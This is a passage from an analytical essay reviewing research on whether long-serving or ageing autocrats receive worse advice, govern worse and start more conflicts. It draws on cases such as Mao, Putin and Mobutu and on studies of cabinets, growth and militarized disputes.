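Not every ruler has to enter the loop. If all rulers expect to be killed when they lose power, whatever they have done, then killing rivals does not worsen their own fate, and they all do it. This outcome is always possible in the model. Under some conditions a peaceful outcome is also possible, in which rulers spare their rivals and sometimes lose power to them and later return. It is easier to sustain when execution is a worse fate for the loser and when killing rivals does little to prevent new challenges. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. Mixed outcomes are possible too, and in these rivals may swap places several times before one of them starts killing.

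Their main result compares the advisers that rulers choose in each case, when neither the ruler nor the opponent has killed anyone yet:

θ(peaceful) ≥ θ(mixed) ≥ θ(repressive)

Advisers are no more competent where rulers sometimes kill their rivals than where they spare them, and no more competent where rulers always kill their rivals than where they sometimes do.

### Does the damage come from time in office?

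This model does not take into account how many years a ruler has served. The effect of repression doesn't accumulate either, because the first execution does all the damage. A ruler who killed one rival last month chooses advisers of the same quality as a ruler who has killed ten over thirty years. A newcomer who has never killed a rival also makes that choice if the opponent is known to have killed. In the peaceful outcome, a ruler could reach her thirtieth year with advisers as good as those she started with.

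Egorov and Sonin predict that dictatorships tend to become repressive and incompetent late in a ruler's career. In their model, a ruler who stays longer has been through more power struggles, and so has had more occasions to start killing. If they are right, researchers should find that the quality of advisers drops suddenly after a ruler's first bloody purge, whether that comes in year 2 or year 20, with no steady decline before it.

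Francisco Franco of Spain is a difficult case for Egorov and Sonin's theory. He brought in competent economic reformers between 1957 and 1959, almost twenty years after winning the civil war. Egorov and Sonin say this fits their theory because his repression had fallen sharply by then. But in their model, a ruler who kills is permanently known as a killer, so a drop in repression shouldn't bring back good advisers.

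Rulers also have other ways to protect themselves from talented subordinates. In a model by R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, the ruler appoints the most competent general available and then keeps him short of money. Still, Egorov and Sonin cite five empirical studies that find rulers trading competence for loyalty in various settings, so the basic trade-off seems real, though that doesn't mean it gets worse with tenure.

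### What officials knew before four failed gambles

Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, has studied how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers inform leaders about foreign affairs. In *Bureaucracies at War*, he writes that states have missed their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. He argues that leaders often miscalculate even though someone in their own government knows better. The table lists his four examples and adds how long each leader had been in office.

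| Leader and decision | Years in office | What the leader expected | What officials thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nehru, outposts on the Chinese border, 1961 | 14 | China probably wouldn't retaliate | Defence advisers feared that India couldn't hold the outposts |
| Johnson, escalation in Vietnam, 1965 | 1 | It was the last good chance of winning | War games repeatedly forecast that it would fail |
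| Mao, ambush of Soviet border forces, 1969 | 19 | Moscow would ease tensions | Diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe |
| Sharif, incursion at Kargil in Kashmir, 1999 | 2 | Foreign governments would do little | Diplomats knew that they were unlikely to tolerate it |

Two of these leaders had ruled for more than a decade, but the other two had recently come to power. Three of the four led elected governments. Long rule and dictatorship therefore don't explain every case in which warnings failed to reach the leader.

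Jost blames poor advice on the rules about who reports to whom. In what he calls integrated institutions, officials from different ministries sit on the same bodies and can check each other's reports. In siloed institutions, each ministry reports to the leader separately, so nobody catches a biased report. In fragmented institutions, the leader shuts officials out of decisions, and they lose interest in collecting information that he won't use. For much of Nikita Khrushchev's time in power, for instance, neither the Soviet foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main advisory bodies, and their officials found it hard to speak candidly.

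*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews the book and its data, which cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than other leaders did. The type of institution also predicted how well leaders handled crises better than whether the country was a democracy. However, these findings compare institutions, not the early and late years of one leader's rule.

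Jost's explanation of why leaders accept bad institutions resembles Egorov and Sonin's account of why they accept bad advisers. Officials who share information are more useful to a leader but also better able to embarrass or remove him. A leader who suspects them of disloyalty will keep them apart or shut them out. The two theories differ on what happens when advisers work together. In Jost's theory, bringing officials together makes them dangerous. Egorov and Sonin extend their model to a ruler with two advisers and find that the ruler can appoint more competent ones, because the two would have to coordinate a betrayal.

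One of his cases follows Mao over time. During the 1962 Taiwan crisis, when Beijing feared a Nationalist invasion, Mao let officials from across the government take part in the discussion. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against the party and state establishment, and by the 1969 border conflict he had cut himself off from those officials. Mastro's summary attributes the change to Mao's growing fear of disloyalty. Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* uses the same two crises to argue that fragmented institutions made China more likely to miscalculate.

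This change happened within one ruler's tenure, but it doesn't look like the effect of time alone. Mao had been in power for 13 years when he drew on broad advice to handle the 1962 crisis. His successors also distrusted their officials and so kept them divided, and in 1979 they misjudged a war with Vietnam. Changing leaders didn't solve the problem in China, but India reduced it by setting up a National Security Council in the late 1990s.

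Mastro objects that the book treats the information inside governments as clearer than it usually is. Officials may be as ignorant as the leader, and a leader who receives an accurate report may still distort it to fit what he already believes. Warnings are also easy to find in hindsight, because governments employ so many people that somebody will have predicted failure before almost any war, including the successful ones. To judge whether a leader should have listened, we would need to know how often the same officials had raised false alarms.

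### Following one autocrat over time

*The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?* (Nyrup 2020), an Oxford doctoral thesis, comes closer to testing the effect of tenure because it compares the same autocrat in different years. It describes autocracy as a process of isolation, an idea taken from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. The people around and below the ruler become isolated, more than the ruler himself. If he stops ministers from forming alliances and citizens from organising, neither group can threaten to remove him, and he no longer has to listen to them.

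Nyrup collected yearly lists of cabinet members in 177 countries from 1966 to 2016. To measure how far ministers could restrain a ruler, he divided the average experience of the most important ministers by the ruler's own tenure. He reasons that long-serving ministers know each other and can act together, while newcomers depend on the ruler. Yahya Jammeh of Gambia, for example, had kept only two of his 16 original ministers three years after appointing them.

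The thesis finds that economic growth under the same dictator is slower when he is less constrained. But its measure of constraint falls as a ruler stays in power, even if his ministers' average experience doesn't change. A ruler in his fourth year whose ministers average four years of experience scores 1. If he is still in power 16 years later and his ministers again average four years, he scores 0.2. Unless a test separates constraint from tenure, slower growth under less constrained rulers could simply be slower growth late in their tenure.

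Nyrup's thesis does not measure advice either. Nyrup argues that constraints make decisions more thoughtful and less rushed, but also that they reassure investors and force the ruler to consider what other people want. A ruler who heard every warning could still ruin the economy if nobody could make him act on them.

### Mao and the Great Leap Forward

Egorov and Sonin introduce their theory with a list of disasters, including Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands. We can't tell from this list how common such disasters are, because it leaves out badly advised rulers who never did anything dramatic. It also doesn't suggest that long tenure is typical. Nicholas had reigned for almost twenty years in 1914, but Hitler had been in power for eight in 1941, and Leopoldo Galtieri had led Argentina for less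 than four months when he invaded the Falklands. A single case can still show where information stopped on its way to the ruler.

The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China at high speed, began in 1958 and led to a famine that killed an estimated 20 to 45 million people. One of its campaigns set out to wipe out sparrows because they ate grain. Households beat pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion, and within a year China had hardly any left. But sparrows also eat insects, so locusts multiplied. Deforestation, misuse of pesticides and a shortage of farm workers made the harvests even worse.

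Nyrup cites the China scholar Frederick Teiwes, who says that Mao took account of the different interests within the system until 1958 and overrode them afterwards. In Nyrup's view, Mao met hardly any criticism and would have been more careful if colleagues or an organised opposition had been able to remove him.

During the famine, many local officials did hide the truth from their superiors by reporting enormous harvests, and the state took its share of grain based on those false figures. But Mao also heard the truth from his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in Korea. In July 1959 Peng wrote him a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him, and the campaign intensified.

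Peng was neither incompetent nor silent, so Egorov and Sonin's mechanism doesn't explain why his warning failed. Fear explains more, because after his dismissal officials across China knew what happened to people who brought bad news. But fear explains less about why Mao started the Leap, a year before he punished Peng. Mao may have been overconfident after winning a civil war against long odds. The introduction to *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, ChinaTalk's interview with Jost, also suggests that Mao's early success harmed his later decisions. An overconfident ruler would misjudge things even if his advisers were honest.

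Teiwes' turning point is also hard to reconcile with Jost's. If Mao stopped listening to advisers in 1958, he shouldn't have been taking broad advice about Taiwan in 1962. Perhaps he still listened to advice on foreign threats long after he had stopped listening on the economy. If so, it is misleading to ask whether a ruler is well advised in general.

### Putin and the invasion of Ukraine

Vladimir Putin had dominated Russian politics for 22 years when he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Egorov and Sonin write that he had come to rely increasingly on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and had given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, describes Russia's leaders by 2022 as a mixture of incompetent loyalists and technocrats with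 no political standing of their own. These are a critic's judgements, and some of Putin's subordinates were evidently good at their jobs. Sonin also cites a *Financial Times* report that economic officials who opposed the war managed to keep the economy going once it had begun.

Much of what we know about Putin's decision to go to war comes from journalists, and Egorov and Sonin call the evidence anecdotal. Sonin says that people had predicted the war's costs well, and that some analysts who saw those costs clearly concluded that Putin must be bluffing. The costs were therefore understood at least outside the Kremlin, but it is less clear how much of this knowledge reached Putin.

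Putin may have understood the costs of invading Ukraine and accepted them. Sonin gives a large role to imperial ideology, the belief that Ukraine is an artificial state and really part of Russia. He doesn't think ideology alone explains the war, since many countries that lost empires in the twentieth century never tried to reconquer them. He thinks it also required a system in which one man could act on the idea without anyone testing it. Other scholars emphasise NATO's expansion. Either motive could have led Putin to invade even with excellent advice.

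The decision to invade Ukraine is also less clearly a mistake by Putin's own standards than it once seemed. In an earlier version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) expected the war to destroy his regime "with a high probability". In the 2026 version they wrote of serious damage instead, and Putin was still in power when it appeared.

Russia's poor preparation for the war is the best sign that Putin was misinformed. According to Sonin, neither the army nor other state institutions were ready for the problems that followed. A ruler who knowingly chose a long and difficult war would presumably have prepared for it, so Putin probably expected a much easier one.

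That still doesn't show whether his advisers misled him. Egorov and Sonin report that he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign policy experts unless it fully supported the invasion. If so, some experts did speak up, and the problem was that he wouldn't listen. Egorov and Sonin's model excludes this possibility, because its ruler always follows her adviser's recommendation.

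## Does long rule harm policy and the economy?

We would expect policy to get worse if long-serving rulers hear less of the truth, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to look after the economy, because he will be taxing it for years. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, summarise this argument and the fuller version that Olson published with Martin McGuire in 1996. A "roving bandit" takes everything because he is moving on, while a "stationary bandit" robs the same people every year and loses income if he takes so much that they produce less. The stationary bandit will also pay for roads and schools, since he gets a share of whatever they add to the economy.

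Suppose a ruler takes 30% of national income in tax, and a road costs him 1 and raises national income by 0.5 a year. The road brings him 0.15 a year for as long as he rules. If he has a 5% chance of losing power each year, he can expect about 20 more years in office and 3 in extra tax, so he builds it. If the chance is 20%, he can expect only about 5 years and 0.75 in extra tax, so he doesn't build it.

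A ruler may also want growth because it makes people more willing to accept him, as *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2024) points out. But growth can threaten him. South Korea's dictators developed the economy, which eventually helped to remove them from power, while North Korea's rulers have stayed in power in a country that is still poor.

In 1996 Olson tested his argument with Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer and Stephen Knack, and they found that property and contract rights tended to be more secure under autocrats who had been in power longer. This fits the theory, but long tenure may also result from secure property rights, if they help a ruler stay in power.

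How long a ruler has served is a poor guide to how much longer he will stay. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data on Africa and the Near East, about 89% of rulers kept their jobs from one year to the next, more or less regardless of how long they had served. If so, a ruler in his twentieth year could expect to stay about as long as one in his second, and had no more reason to build a road whose benefits would take years to arrive.

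Mobutu Sese Seko plundered Zaire even though he ruled it for 32 years, from 1965 to 1997. According to Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, he amassed about $5 billion while the average Zairean's income fell by at least half. Olson could still be right, because his argument is about how long a ruler expects to stay, and Mobutu may have felt unsafe throughout his rule. The theory is therefore hard to test, since researchers can count a ruler's years in office but can't observe his expectations.

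### Why loyal supporters cost less

In *Political Life Cycles* (2026), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita reach the opposite conclusion to Olson. They start from the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler can reward them with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, which only they receive, such as permission to engage in corruption.

A new ruler takes help from anyone who offers it, and only later learns which of these supporters he likes and trusts. This takes time because they all try to please him. He also assures each of them of his trust until he dismisses them. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers had left by the end of 1959, his first year in power, and four more left in 1960.

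In the model, the ruler has a chance q each year of detecting any given supporter he distrusts, and he replaces everyone he detects. If a₀ is the share of the coalition he trusts at the start, the share after t years is

a(t) = a₀ / (a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − q)^t)

and a supporter's average risk of dismissal in the following year is (1 − a(t))q. The table shows what happens if the ruler distrusts half his coalition at the start and has a 20% chance of detecting each such member every year.

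| Years in office | Share he distrusts | Average risk of dismissal | Risk if half of all replacements are also distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The last column departs from the model. Melnick and colleagues assume that the ruler also learns about people outside the coalition, so the replacements are as well vetted as the supporters who stay. If he had to choose replacements without this knowledge, the average risk would fall more slowly. A founding supporter who remains after ten years has a risk of 1.9% either way, because the ruler has had ten chances to find a reason to dismiss him.

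At the start of a ruler's tenure, a supporter has a 55% chance of still being in the coalition ten years later, provided the ruler lasts that long. A founding supporter who is still there after ten years has a 91% chance of staying ten more. By then he has much more to lose if someone overthrows the ruler, so he is more loyal.

The supporters keep the ruler as long as

u + y ≥ v + c

where u is the value of this year's rewards, y is the value of the future rewards they expect, v is their dissatisfaction with him on everything else, and c is what they would get if they deposed him. As y rises, the ruler can reduce u. He doesn't reduce it by the full amount, because he also values the extra safety. If y rises from 5 to 7, for instance, he might cut u from 4 to 3. He then spends less on his supporters, and they will still put up with more dissatisfaction than before.

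Public goods, such as roads and hospitals, decline most. They benefit the ruler's supporters along with everyone else, and they give other people less reason to rebel. Once his supporters are loyal enough to put down a revolt, fewer people attempt one, and the ruler has less need to placate the public. He therefore cuts public goods, and private goods make up a larger share of the remaining rewards.

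Papaioannou and van Zanden, drawing on the economist Ronald Wintrobe, also describe trust developing in almost the opposite way. People are too afraid of a dictator to show disloyalty, so he can never tell who is loyal. He gradually drops his independent colleagues, relies on relatives and flatterers, and may become paranoid. Both accounts predict that policy will get worse, so evidence that it does can't show which is right.

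Dismissals would be better evidence, since Melnick and colleagues expect them to become rarer as tenure lengthens. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that purges of army officers become more common instead. This fits the model poorly, although officers are only part of a ruler's coalition.

The model also excludes Olson's argument. Its ruler has a fixed revenue and thinks only about the current period, so he would never build the road. If he looked further ahead, greater security would give him a reason to invest but also let him pay his supporters less, and we couldn't say in advance which effect would matter more.

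### The effect on public goods and freedoms

Melnick and colleagues tested their predictions on data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Most of their measures are expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project on democracy. The researchers measure public goods by how equally people of different political groups can get public services, and private goods by corruption in the public sector. "Total rewards" are the sum of these two ratings and one for freedom of assembly.

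All the main predictions held up, but the effects were small. The table compares a ruler's tenth year with his first, and a fairly large winning coalition with a fairly small one. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Tenth year instead of first | Large coalition instead of small |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | down 0.13 | up about 1 |
| Equal access to public services | down about 0.1 | up about 0.4 |
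| Private goods as a share of public and private goods | up about 0.1 | down about 0.25 |
| Freedom of assembly | down about 0.2 | up 1.2 |

Melnick and colleagues say that the effects of tenure are small relative to differences between institutions. They found that restrictions on the press and the use of torture increased with tenure, but a broader scale of political terror showed no clear change. These increases add some support to the claim that long-serving rulers become more repressive.

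Their equations use the logarithm of tenure, so the move from year 1 to year 2 has the same effect as the move from year 10 to year 20. On this curve, the decline over the first ten years reaches its halfway point shortly after year 3, and a thirtieth year adds very little. But they chose the curve in advance, so their results don't establish that the decline has this shape.

The comparison with institutions may also understate the importance of tenure. Melnick and colleagues hold the previous year's coalition size constant, but rulers often reduce the number of people they depend on. If a ruler spends ten years doing this and public services then get worse, the harm appears in the estimates as an effect of the smaller coalition, not of his long tenure. Melnick and colleagues acknowledge that rulers change institutions in this way and call their approach an imperfect substitute for watching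 rulers whose institutions stay the same.

Survivor selection could bias the estimates in the other direction, because the main results compare different rulers of the same country, and those who lasted may have been more corrupt from the start. When Melnick and colleagues compared each ruler only with himself, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant. The other estimates were in the same direction but were too imprecise to rule out chance. This test is demanding because the average tenure is only about four years and because, with constants for both ruler and year, the data can reveal only a bend in the effect of tenure, for the reason given in the first section.

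The results for government spending were weaker. Spending on health, education and defence changed with tenure in the predicted direction, but the changes were not statistically significant. Melnick and colleagues argue that spending is a poor measure of public goods, since an education budget can pay for the foreign schooling of officials' children. The World Bank's spending figures are also missing for many of the autocracies where long tenures are most common.

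### Years in office and growth

Melnick and colleagues know of no earlier study of these life cycles, but Papaioannou and van Zanden had already looked for a "dictator's cycle" in economic growth. They were struck by four African rulers: Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, Mobutu, Gaddafi and Mugabe. In each country, income per person grew fairly well at first and then fell dramatically. Libya's recovered later, mainly because of oil, but in 2008 it was still only a third of its mid-1960s level.

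To see if this was typical, they studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Each extra year under the same ruler went with annual growth that was 0.13 percentage points lower, so growth in the twentieth year was about 2.6 points lower. Taken literally, the estimate implies that after twenty years the accumulated losses would leave income per person about a quarter lower than if tenure had no effect. Inflation was also higher and democratic institutions were worse under long-serving rulers.

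The effect was strong in countries without oil, but Papaioannou and van Zanden found none in oil producers, where a ruler can rely on oil revenue instead of extracting money from the rest of the economy. It was especially strong in single-party regimes. It largely disappeared in countries with a long history of statehood, perhaps because older institutions restrained their rulers. When they added Latin America to the sample, the effect became smaller but did not disappear.

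Their statistical method uses past values of investment, trade, schooling and inflation to reduce the risk of mistaking growth's effect on these variables for their effect on growth, but it doesn't do the same for years in office. If recessions drive rulers from office, those who remain will tend to have healthy economies, which would hide some of the harm of long tenure. But the method also doesn't compare each ruler's later years with his earlier ones, so the rulers who lasted may have been worse for growth from the beginning.

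Papaioannou and van Zanden also changed their explanation. In 2012 they suggested that a dictator's time horizon shrinks, turning him from a stationary bandit into a roving one, or that he stops getting reliable information. The shrinking horizon is hard to reconcile with their own finding that a ruler's chance of losing power hardly changes with tenure. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), attributes the effect to poor information and changes in the ruler's personality. Their growth figures can't separate these explanations because the figures don't measure the information a ruler receives or his personality.

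### Age and growth

A shrinking time horizon makes more sense as an effect of old age than of long rule. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau model a dictator who must spread the economy's resources over his reign without knowing when death or a rival will end it. If either risk rises, he uses up more of those resources now, and growth falls.

The economist Christian Bjørnskov writes in *Gamle diktatorer viser os* (2021), an article for the Danish newspaper Børsen, that a country's annual growth typically falls by one percentage point as its dictator ages from 60 to 70. That is a large loss where growth of 2% is normal.

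Jong-A-Pin and Mierau use a separate constant for each year and each dictator, so they can detect only a bend in the effect of age. The figure of one point for the whole decade therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

The effect is also surprisingly large for the model's mechanism to produce. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance of being overthrown each year, and his annual chance of dying is 1% at 60 and 2.5% at 70. If these risks stayed constant from each age on, he could expect about nine more years in power at 60 and eight at 70. Losing one year out of nine seems too little to halve a country's growth. Perhaps older dictators are also easier to overthrow, which would shorten their horizons further, or illness makes them worse at governing.

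Separate evidence suggests that short horizons matter. Rizio and Skali cite a 2018 study by Sidorkin and Vorobyev, which found that Russia's regional governors were more corrupt near the expected end of their tenures. A governor can expect to lose his job at any age, so this result doesn't depend on growing old.

The studies of age and tenure may partly be measuring the same decline. Ten more years in office lower annual growth by about 1.3 percentage points in Papaioannou and van Zanden's main estimate, and being ten years older lowers it by about one point in Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's. Papaioannou and van Zanden do not control for age, which rises with tenure, so we shouldn't add the two figures. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau report that their result holds when they account for tenure, so the evidence for an effect of age is somewhat stronger.

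Bjørnskov suggests that a coup against an old dictator may be good news for investors, and mentions the overthrow of Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, who was 75. Sudan has since fallen into civil war, so removing an ageing ruler can do more harm than leaving him in power, even if ageing rulers are bad for growth.

### How much growth can we put down to the ruler?

All these studies assume that rulers affect growth. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in 2005 by looking at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Growth changed significantly after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. The test looked for changes in either direction, so it didn't show whether the autocrats had helped or hurt growth.

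Easterly and Pennings (2017) report in *Shrinking dictators* that the result reversed when other economists repeated the analysis with a newer edition of the same growth data. Democratic leaders, rather than autocrats, now seemed to affect growth. The analysis relied on few deaths, only 22 of them among democratic leaders, so revisions to a handful of countries' figures could change the result substantially.

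Easterly and Pennings tried to work out how much any particular leader contributes. They borrowed a method for judging teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher with one excellent class may be good or may have been lucky, so the method moves the estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there is less evidence. In the simplest version, the share of a leader's above-average growth that we should credit to him is

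s² / (s² + n²/T)

where s is how much leaders really differ, n is how much growth varies from year to year for other reasons, and T is the leader's years in office. If s is 1.5 percentage points and n is 6, a leader who has served for four years should get 20% of the credit, and one who has served for sixteen should get 50%. The full method also allows for the country's usual growth rate, world commodity prices and regional booms.

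In the real data, only an eighth to a quarter of any extra growth under a leader counts towards his estimated contribution. If a country grows four percentage points faster than expected under a dictator, the best guess is that he added between half a point and one point. Celebrated autocrats often rank below little-known leaders, and the rankings change from one set of growth data to another. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, whose government carried out the Gwangju massacre, is one of the few autocrats who consistently rank high.

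This is a good reason to distrust stories about individual countries, including the four that Papaioannou and van Zanden began with. Luck is less of a problem for their main estimate, because it tends to average out across many rulers. Easterly and Pennings' method also gives each leader a single score for his whole time in office. A dictator who did well for ten years and terribly for the next ten would come out as average, so their results can't show whether rulers get worse over time.

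Some rulers will preside over a boom by luck alone, so Rizio and Skali tested whether autocrats with unusually high or low economic growth are more common than chance predicts. Across 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, those with low growth were significantly more common than chance predicts, while those with high growth were about as common.

Rizio and Skali then compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Under the apparently successful autocrats, growth over the next five or ten years was no higher than before, so these rulers seem to have inherited a boom. Under the others, growth fell. Part of that fall is to be expected, since Rizio and Skali chose them because growth under them was low. But choosing the successful autocrats for high growth should likewise have produced a rise, and there was none.

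If growth drops within a few years of a bad autocrat's arrival, at least some of the harm comes from who he is or how he took power, not from how long he stays. A long tenure would still increase the total harm, because a bad ruler would have more years to do damage, but each year need not be worse than the one before.

### Long-lived rulers and long-lived regimes

A regime can last much longer than any of its rulers, and its age may affect growth differently than a ruler's tenure does. Grier and Munger (2006), in *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth*, studied 134 countries from 1950 to 2003. Growth in autocracies rose quickly until the regime was about 35 years old and then fell. In other regimes it rose slowly for at least a century.

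The first part of this pattern fits Olson's argument better than any finding from the studies of individual dictators. A party that expects to govern for another fifty years has a reason to build roads even if its leader is 80. A king who plans to leave his country to his son has a similar reason, and Papaioannou and van Zanden found that tenure had a weaker effect in monarchies than in single-party regimes. That difference is harder to explain with Olson's argument, since a ruling party should also have a long horizon. But in many of the African cases, the party may have been little more than the ruler's own creation.

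Personalism may therefore matter more than the number of years a ruler has served. Blattman and colleagues argue that economies grow more slowly under personalist rule. A summary of their paper from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, lists lower productivity, less private investment, worse public goods and more conflict as likely reasons, although which of these appear depends on how researchers measure personalism. Institutionalized autocracies did not consistently grow more slowly than democracies.

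Rulers tend to gather personal power as they stay in office, so some of the harm that Papaioannou and van Zanden found could come from growing personalism. If so, a dictator whose party could still restrain him in his twentieth year might do no more damage then than in his second.

### Does policy change more when the ruler changes?

Slow growth isn't evidence that a ruler has become rigid, because drastic policy changes can also ruin an economy, as Mao's did in China. To test whether long-serving rulers cling to failing programmes, researchers would have to compare how readily the same rulers abandon such programmes early and late in their tenure.

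It is easier to check whether policy changes when a new ruler takes over, and in foreign affairs it often does. Melnick and colleagues cite work by Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll, among others, on how a change of leader can alter a country's relations with other countries. Melnick and colleagues' own estimates imply that replacing a ruler in his tenth year reverses ten years of decline at once, but this is partly because their equations start every new ruler at the beginning of the same curve.

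China is probably the best-known example. Mao defended collective farming until his death in 1976, and China began to dismantle it within a few years, under Deng Xiaoping. Deng was already 74 when he became the country's leading figure in 1978, but he was new to supreme power, and he changed far more than Mao had been willing to in his last years. This suggests that old age alone doesn't make rulers rigid.

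However, a successor's reforms don't prove that the previous ruler had become rigid. The successor is a different person with different supporters, and would have changed some policies even if his predecessor had served only a year. Countries also often replace their rulers during a crisis, when policy might have changed anyway. And a ruler who enacted everything he believed in during his first five years has little left to change, even if he is still open to change.

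Some rulers also adopt reforms late in their tenure. Franco, for example, brought in economic reformers almost twenty years after winning the Spanish civil war. A few such cases aren't enough to establish how common late reform is.

A policy can also become more harmful over time without changing. Rizio and Skali describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which a country's leading business owners get the government to keep new competitors out. This does little harm at first, because the owners are among the most productive people in the country. As new industries appear, the people best suited to run them are increasingly outsiders, so the barriers do more harm. An economy run by this elite may grow faster than a democracy's for a while and then fall behind. The model is about a ruling class, but a single ruler could cause the same problem by keeping policies that had suited the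 economy when he took power.

Companies offer a loose comparison. In Børsen, Bjørnskov argues that ageing chief executives can also lose interest in investments that will pay off only after they have left. He thinks family firms suffer less from this because the owners expect their relatives to take over. He gives no figures for companies, so this is only an analogy. Rizio and Skali cite a review of 152 studies in which people with authoritarian bosses performed worse and were less creative, but that concerns leadership style, not years in the job. A chief executive has a board that can dismiss him and competitors that can put a badly run company out of business. A dictator in power for thirty years may have neither, so his mistakes can go on for much longer.

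## Are older or longer-serving rulers more likely to go to war?

Rulers usually have more say over foreign policy than over the economy, so any effect of age or long rule might be easier to see in their wars than in economic growth. But the evidence on age is contradictory. Across countries, older leaders start more conflicts than younger ones. Yet when an older candidate narrowly beats a much younger one in an election, the country becomes much less likely to fight.

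Most of this research counts militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. These range from threats to full-scale war, so more disputes don't necessarily mean more wars.

### Older leaders and disputes

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. The sample is smaller than it sounds. Even 200 countries make only 19,900 different pairs, so the same pairs must appear many times, and there are far fewer leaders than pairs.

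Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that older leaders have shorter time horizons. *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Calin and Prins, 2015) quotes their argument that an older leader has to build his legacy faster and may therefore accept risks he would otherwise avoid.

Older leaders started more disputes in democracies, and the effect of age was largest in intermediate regimes. But in personalist regimes the pattern reversed, and the risk of conflict relative to other regimes fell as the ruler's age increased.

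This reversal is a problem for the legacy explanation. A president will leave office in a few years whether he is 50 or 75, while a personalist ruler may stay until he dies. Old age therefore shortens a personalist ruler's remaining time in power more than a president's. If rulers start disputes because they are running out of time, the personalist ruler should start more as he ages. The reversal also doesn't fit Nyrup's claim that ageing dictators bring more international conflict, at least for the most personalist dictators.

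Perhaps old personalist rulers feel safer at home, since *Alternation through Death* links older dictators to fewer rebellions. Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, found such a link only in weakly institutionalized autocracies, which lack a ruling party, junta or royal family to control or replace the ruler. They also cite later work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who argue that leaders have a reason to start conflicts abroad if they expect their opponents to remove them by force. An old personalist ruler whose opponents are waiting for him to die would have less reason to start one. That could explain the reversal, but it combines two separate findings and isn't a tested result.

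Age may also stand in for what leaders did earlier in life. In *The Experiences That Matter I*, a chapter of *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) consider age alongside military service, rebellion and education. They find that leaders who served in the armed forces but never saw combat are among the most likely to start conflicts. They also argue that former rebels such as Mao and Gaddafi are less reluctant to use force, partly because they believe violence works. Education seems to make no difference.

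These findings make it harder to interpret comparisons by age. A leader who was 60 in 1975 had been old enough to fight in the Second World War, while one who was 40 had been a child. If the older man was quicker to threaten his neighbours, the reason could be his age or his military past.

### When the older candidate narrowly wins

In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) used a regression discontinuity design to study close elections for national leader between candidates far apart in age. Countries where the older candidate narrowly won were much less likely to enter military conflict than countries where the younger candidate did.

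The effect was much larger in more consolidated democracies and in presidential democracies where the president's party controls the legislature. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that a leader's personal traits matter more when he is politically secure and other politicians can't easily block him. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because they divide the elections into smaller groups.

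The three scholars connect their finding to research on aggression, which tends to decline throughout adulthood, particularly in men. Crime also falls steeply after late adolescence and keeps falling from people's forties and fifties into their sixties and seventies. The comparison is limited because many assaults are impulsive acts by one person, while a war usually takes weeks or months of preparation and the cooperation of thousands of people.

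Bertoli and colleagues give the example of Franz Josef of Austria. During the Crimean War, at 23, he broke with Russia against the advice of Prince Metternich, a statesman of 80. They also blame that decision for the First World War, which began when he was 83, because it set off a rivalry with Russia in the Balkans. But someone who counted wars by the ruler's age would record the First World War as the decision of a very old man.

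### Why the two findings conflict

Voters may choose older leaders because they expect conflict. Magni Berton and Panel cite experiments from 2012 in which people preferred older-looking leaders in wartime. This preference could make older leaders look more warlike than younger ones even if they are more peaceful.

In a hypothetical example, 100 countries have a dangerous neighbour and 100 do not. With a dangerous neighbour, the chance of conflict is 30% under a young leader and 20% under an old one. Without a dangerous neighbour, the chances are 6% and 4%. Old leaders therefore reduce the risk by a third in both groups. But voters prefer old leaders in the threatened countries and young ones in the others.

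| | Old leaders | Young leaders |
|---|---|---|
| In dangerous countries | 80 | 20 |
| In quiet countries | 20 | 80 |
| Expected number of conflicts | 16.8 | 10.8 |

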